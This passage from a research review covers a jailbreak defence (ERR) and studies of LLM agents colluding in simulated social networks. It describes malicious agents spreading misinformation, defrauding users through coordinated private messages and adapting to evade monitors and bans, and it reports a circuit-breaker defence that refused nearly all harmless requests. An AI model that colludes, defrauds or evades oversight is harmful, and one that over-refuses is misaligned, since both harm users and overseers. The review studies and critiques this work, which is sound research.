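The results for Llama-3.1-8B include FalseReject, a set of harmless requests that a cautious model may wrongly refuse.

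| Llama-3.1-8B | Success rate of ethical-dilemma attacks | Refusals on FalseReject | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66% | 42% | 61% | 92.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 13% | 93% | 53% | 84.4% |
| ERR | 1% | 60% | 56% | 91.8% |
| ERR trained on full conversations | 0% | 19% | 51% | 89.6% |

In the circuit-breaker row, the model resisted most of the attacks but also refused nearly all the harmless requests in this set, a drawback that the 2025 study did not measure. ERR trained on full conversations refused fewer harmless requests than the original model did. The team also tested ERR against two attacks that were not used to produce its training data, and their success rates on Llama fell from 20% and 23% to at most 1%. This is a better test of unfamiliar requests than the 2025 defence received, but it is still small.

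The claim that ERR preserves usefulness is too strong. The version trained on full conversations lost ten points on MMLU, so either the gate stayed partly open on ordinary exam questions or the team set the minimum above zero. On the other model they trained, Mistral-7B, the programming score fell from 66% to about 52%. It is also uncertain how well the gate would recognise new kinds of attack. In the team's tests, classifiers at layers 20 to 24 recognised them best and those in the early layers failed, but the gate has to be at layer 12 to act in time. Developers would also have to find the right layers again for each new model design. Chua and colleagues have tried ERR only on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

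## Fraud and misinformation by groups of AI agents

In 2025, Ren and co-authors built two simulations in which malicious LLM agents share a network with ordinary users, and measured how much harm the malicious agents did. The ordinary users are also played by LLMs.

### The simulated network

Both studies use OASIS, an open-source simulator of sites such as Twitter and Reddit. Jing Shao and Zhenfei Yin are among its authors. OASIS can simulate up to a million users, each with its own profile. At each time step, a recommendation system shows an agent some posts, and the agent chooses from 23 actions, such as posting, commenting or following someone. The simulator then updates the network for the next step.

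OASIS had no way for agents to work as a group. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* added a shared memory for the malicious agents. After acting, each agent also wrote notes on what worked, and its partners could read them. Without these notes, the groups did less harm and adapted less. Ren, Sitao Xie and Longxuan Wei contributed equally to the paper, which they wrote with Yin, Yan, Ma and Shao.

### Groups with and without a leader

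The standard set-up had 100 malicious and 900 ordinary agents, mostly running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. In the misinformation setting, the malicious agents spread false news, and the team counted the likes, reposts and comments their posts drew from ordinary users. In the e-commerce setting, the malicious agents posed as buyers and sellers, and the team tracked the dishonest sellers' sales and profits. The team ran each experiment ten times.

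In some groups, a leader agent reviewed progress and sent instructions to the others. In leaderless groups, each agent could recognise its partners' posts and decided for itself whether to support them. The leaderless groups did more harm in both settings. Ren and colleagues explain this by saying that agents under a leader came to behave alike, while independent agents tried a wider range of approaches. That is plausible, but a model this small may also be a poor leader. The team's other model, Llama-3.1-8B, is about the same size, and a stronger leader might reverse the result.

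The paper gives two accounts of the effect of group size. In the introduction, the team reports a "phase transition" in which a single malicious agent reduced the spread of misinformation, while groups of more than ten increased it significantly. In the results section, likes, comments and reposts rise steadily as the group grows from 1 agent to 100, with each extra agent adding less once the group is fairly large. Both accounts could be true if one malicious agent does less harm than none and the harm then climbs steadily. But that experiment starts at one agent, so it can't confirm the initial fall, and a phase transition would be an abrupt change at some threshold, not a steady rise. The safer conclusion is that larger groups did more harm. The team held total malicious activity constant, so the increase came from spreading that activity over more accounts.

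The team also tested three defences. One gave ordinary users accurate information about common false claims in advance. Another put a warning on every malicious post halfway through the run. In the third, GPT-4 reviewed accounts at regular intervals, and the simulator banned those GPT-4 judged malicious. The warnings worked best, followed by the bans. With warnings, misinformation spread more slowly and the dishonest sellers' profits stopped growing. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 91.3% over successive checks. Because 90% of the agents were ordinary at the start, a detector that never flagged anyone would have scored about 90%.

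The malicious agents changed their behaviour in response to both warnings and bans. Ren and colleagues conclude that traditional interventions "fail as agents adapt", but this overstates their results, since the warnings clearly helped. Warnings would probably help a real platform less, because it would not know exactly which posts were malicious.

### The financial-fraud benchmark

The second study adds private messages and money transfers to OASIS. An early version appeared in July 2025 in the collusion section of Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The full version, *When AI Agents Collude Online*, appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Ren and Zhijie Zheng contributed equally, with Jiaxuan Guo, Yan, Ma and Shao as coauthors.

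Ren and colleagues took 28 types of fraud from a Stanford taxonomy, including lottery, romance, charity and investment scams, and built a set of 2,800 fraudulent posts. The main test started with 140 posts, 10 malicious agents and 100 ordinary agents. The team tried 16 models as the malicious agents and normally used Qwen-2.5-32B for the ordinary ones. Malicious agents could write privately to possible victims and to each other, and ordinary agents could also write to one another.

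The study has two main measures:

R_pop = ordinary users who fell for a fraud / all ordinary users

R_conv = private conversations that ended in a successful fraud / all private conversations between malicious and ordinary agents

When DeepSeek-R1 played the malicious agents, 41 of the 100 ordinary users fell for a fraud, a population fraud rate (R_pop) of 41%. When the malicious agents could not coordinate privately, the number of victims fell to 17, and the conversation fraud rate (R_conv) fell from 60.2% to 35.0%.

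The number of victims can rise even when the population rate falls. With DeepSeek-V3 in the malicious role, the team kept the number of malicious agents at 10 and raised the number of ordinary users from 100 to 200. The population rate fell from 12% to 7.5%, but the number of victims rose from 12 to 15. With 500 ordinary users, the rate was 1.4%, or 7 victims.

### Capability and refusals

The team also gave each model a capability score from 0 to 1, based on tests of coding, mathematics, reasoning and other skills. These are eight of the models:

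| Malicious model | Capability score | Population fraud rate | Conversation fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 4% | 11.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.50 | 2% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.73 | 11% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.86 | 41% | 60.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.87 | 5% | 21.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.87 | 17% | 64.0% |
| o4-mini | 0.96 | 6% | 44.4% |

More capable models tended to defraud more users. No model that scored below 0.7 defrauded more than 6 of the 100 users. Above that score the results varied widely, and the four most capable models defrauded between 5 and 41 users. The weakest models defrauded a few users without a single successful conversation because, as Shanghai AI Lab explains, some users sent money directly in response to a public post.

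Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in a slightly larger share of its conversations than DeepSeek-R1 but defrauded fewer than half as many users. DeepSeek-R1's agents were more active in public and worked together more, with 41% of users privately contacted by at least two of them, compared with 6% for DeepSeek-V3's agents. Qwen-2.5-72B's agents wrote more posts than DeepSeek-R1's but defrauded only 2 users, so activity alone was not enough.

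The models rarely refused. Llama-3.1-405B often chose to do nothing, but even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the team calls the most conservative model, refused only 0.3% of the time. Ren and colleagues conclude that current safety training does not carry over to agents. Ren's earlier work found much the same for longer conversations. Some of the models may also have recognised the network as a simulation and played along.

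The team told each malicious agent that it belonged to a group running scams and should get as many users as possible to send money. The agents could choose their methods and whether to cooperate, so their collusion was "spontaneous", as the paper puts it, only in that limited sense. The study therefore measures misuse, or how much these models would help a human criminal. It provides no evidence on whether agents would commit fraud unprompted.

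### Countermeasures and their limits

Ren and colleagues tested three countermeasures with DeepSeek-V3 as the malicious model.

| Countermeasure | Population fraud rate | Conversation fraud rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 45.8% |
| Warning labels on posts and private chats | 10% | 50.0% |
| Removal of flagged accounts | 3% | 6.7% |
| Warnings shared among all ordinary users | 2% | 12.5% |

The baseline varies between tests. With the standard 10 malicious and 100 ordinary agents and no countermeasures, DeepSeek-V3's population rate is 11% in the main results, 12% in the test of different ratios, 15% in this test and 18% in a test of scale. The conversation rate is exactly 45.8% in the first three cases, so they may come from the same run with the victims counted differently. The five-point improvement from warning labels is smaller than the seven-point spread between baselines, and would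 shrink to one point if the right baseline were 11%. The other two countermeasures look effective against any of these baselines. The 24-point effect of private coordination on DeepSeek-R1 is also much larger than the spread.

The team interprets the rise in the conversation rate under warning labels, from 45.8% to 50%, as a sign that the malicious agents adapted. This is weak evidence, because 11 successes in 24 conversations would give 45.8% and 12 would give 50%.

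To decide which accounts to remove, a separate copy of DeepSeek-V3 monitored users' public activity, gave each user a risk score and flagged those above a threshold. There is better evidence of adaptation here, because the share of malicious agents that the monitor detected fell from about 90% to about 75% when the team let the remaining ones react to each round of removals. The monitor still removed no ordinary users.

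In ten other runs, the monitor also removed only malicious accounts. If each run had the usual 100 ordinary users, the monitor wrongly removed none of the 1,000 ordinary users, but its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. On a network of 100 million people, that could mean 300,000 wrongful bans. A platform would need a much larger test before relying on such a monitor without human review.

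For the third countermeasure, the team instructed ordinary users to warn others when they detected or fell for a fraud. The instruction worked nearly as well when only half of them received it. However, it also reminds a model that fraud is a danger, so some of the benefit may come from extra caution rather than shared warnings.

The choice of model to play the victims had as large an effect as the best countermeasures. DeepSeek-V3's agents defrauded 11% of the users played by Qwen-2.5-32B, 4% of those played by the larger Qwen-2.5-72B and 1% of those played by DeepSeek-V3 itself. People may be harder or easier to deceive than any of these models, so the rates don't estimate how many people would lose money. Comparisons between conditions, such as with and without private coordination, are more informative than the rates themselves.

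### The laboratory's risk report

Shanghai AI Lab's July 2025 report covers 18 models and seven risks: cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion. For most of these risks, it places models in a green, yellow or red zone, where red means developers should suspend development or deployment. No model reached the red zone. The report assigns no zone for collusion because that risk also depends on the people and institutions around a model, which tests of the model's abilities cannot measure.

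The collusion section concludes that more capable models pose a greater risk of collusion, and that agents working together can do harm that none could do alone. Testing models one at a time may therefore miss part of the danger. Most of the section's figures reappear in the later fraud paper, including the 17% and 41% for DeepSeek-R1, so the paper extends the experiment but does not independently confirm it. One figure, Claude Sonnet 4's population rate, is 11% in the report but 17% in the paper's main table. The paper's appendix also implies 11%, so the table's figure is probably a mistake.

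On the homepage, Ren claims the role of "Leader of the Collusion Risk Section". The report's authorship statement lists Ren as one of 15 core contributors and Guo as one of five leads, who each managed a sub-team. The statement does not match people to sections, so it can't be used to check Ren's description.

Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, discussed the report in his newsletter, *Import AI 422*. He was most struck by how familiar it looked, with "almost a 1:1 overlap" between the risks it lists and those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google test for. He found this reassuring, given the tensions between the United States and China. He thought two of the other experiments, on honesty under pressure and on deliberate underperformance, were not entirely well constructed. On collusion, he wrote only that there was a small amount of it, mostly in DeepSeek-R1. This is milder than the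 report's own language but fits its figures, since the agents defrauded 6 users or fewer in 16 of the 21 model configurations tested. Clark does not mention Ren by name.

The laboratory published version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) in February 2026. Ren is not among its 21 authors. This version updated five of the seven risks but not collusion, which may be why Ren is not listed, though Guo still is.

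Liu and colleagues studied agents on Moltbook, a real network where agents read and post on a forum. They tested whether agents became less safe as they rewrote their own instructions after reading the forum. Attacks on the agents instead succeeded somewhat less often, perhaps because many of the posts were about safety. The test covered only a few open models and did not involve groups with a shared harmful goal, so it doesn't contradict Ren's results. But it suggests that contact with other agents can make an agent safer as well as more dangerous.

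### Other research on collusion in 2026

*WolfSociety*, a September 2026 paper by other researchers, cites the fraud study. It examines how collective risk changes with the number of harmful agents in financial agent societies.

The market simulations in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggest that collusion is less predictable than Ren's results might imply. The researchers ran the simulation five times with each of three sets of instructions. Agents colluded in one run with the basic instructions, in none when they also received strategic guidance, and in three when they had a persona that pursued long-term benefits. The researchers suspect that more capable agents will collude more often, which would match the trend in the fraud benchmark. Five runs per version are too few to establish even the persona's effect, since a difference as large as none versus three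 would arise by chance about one time in six.
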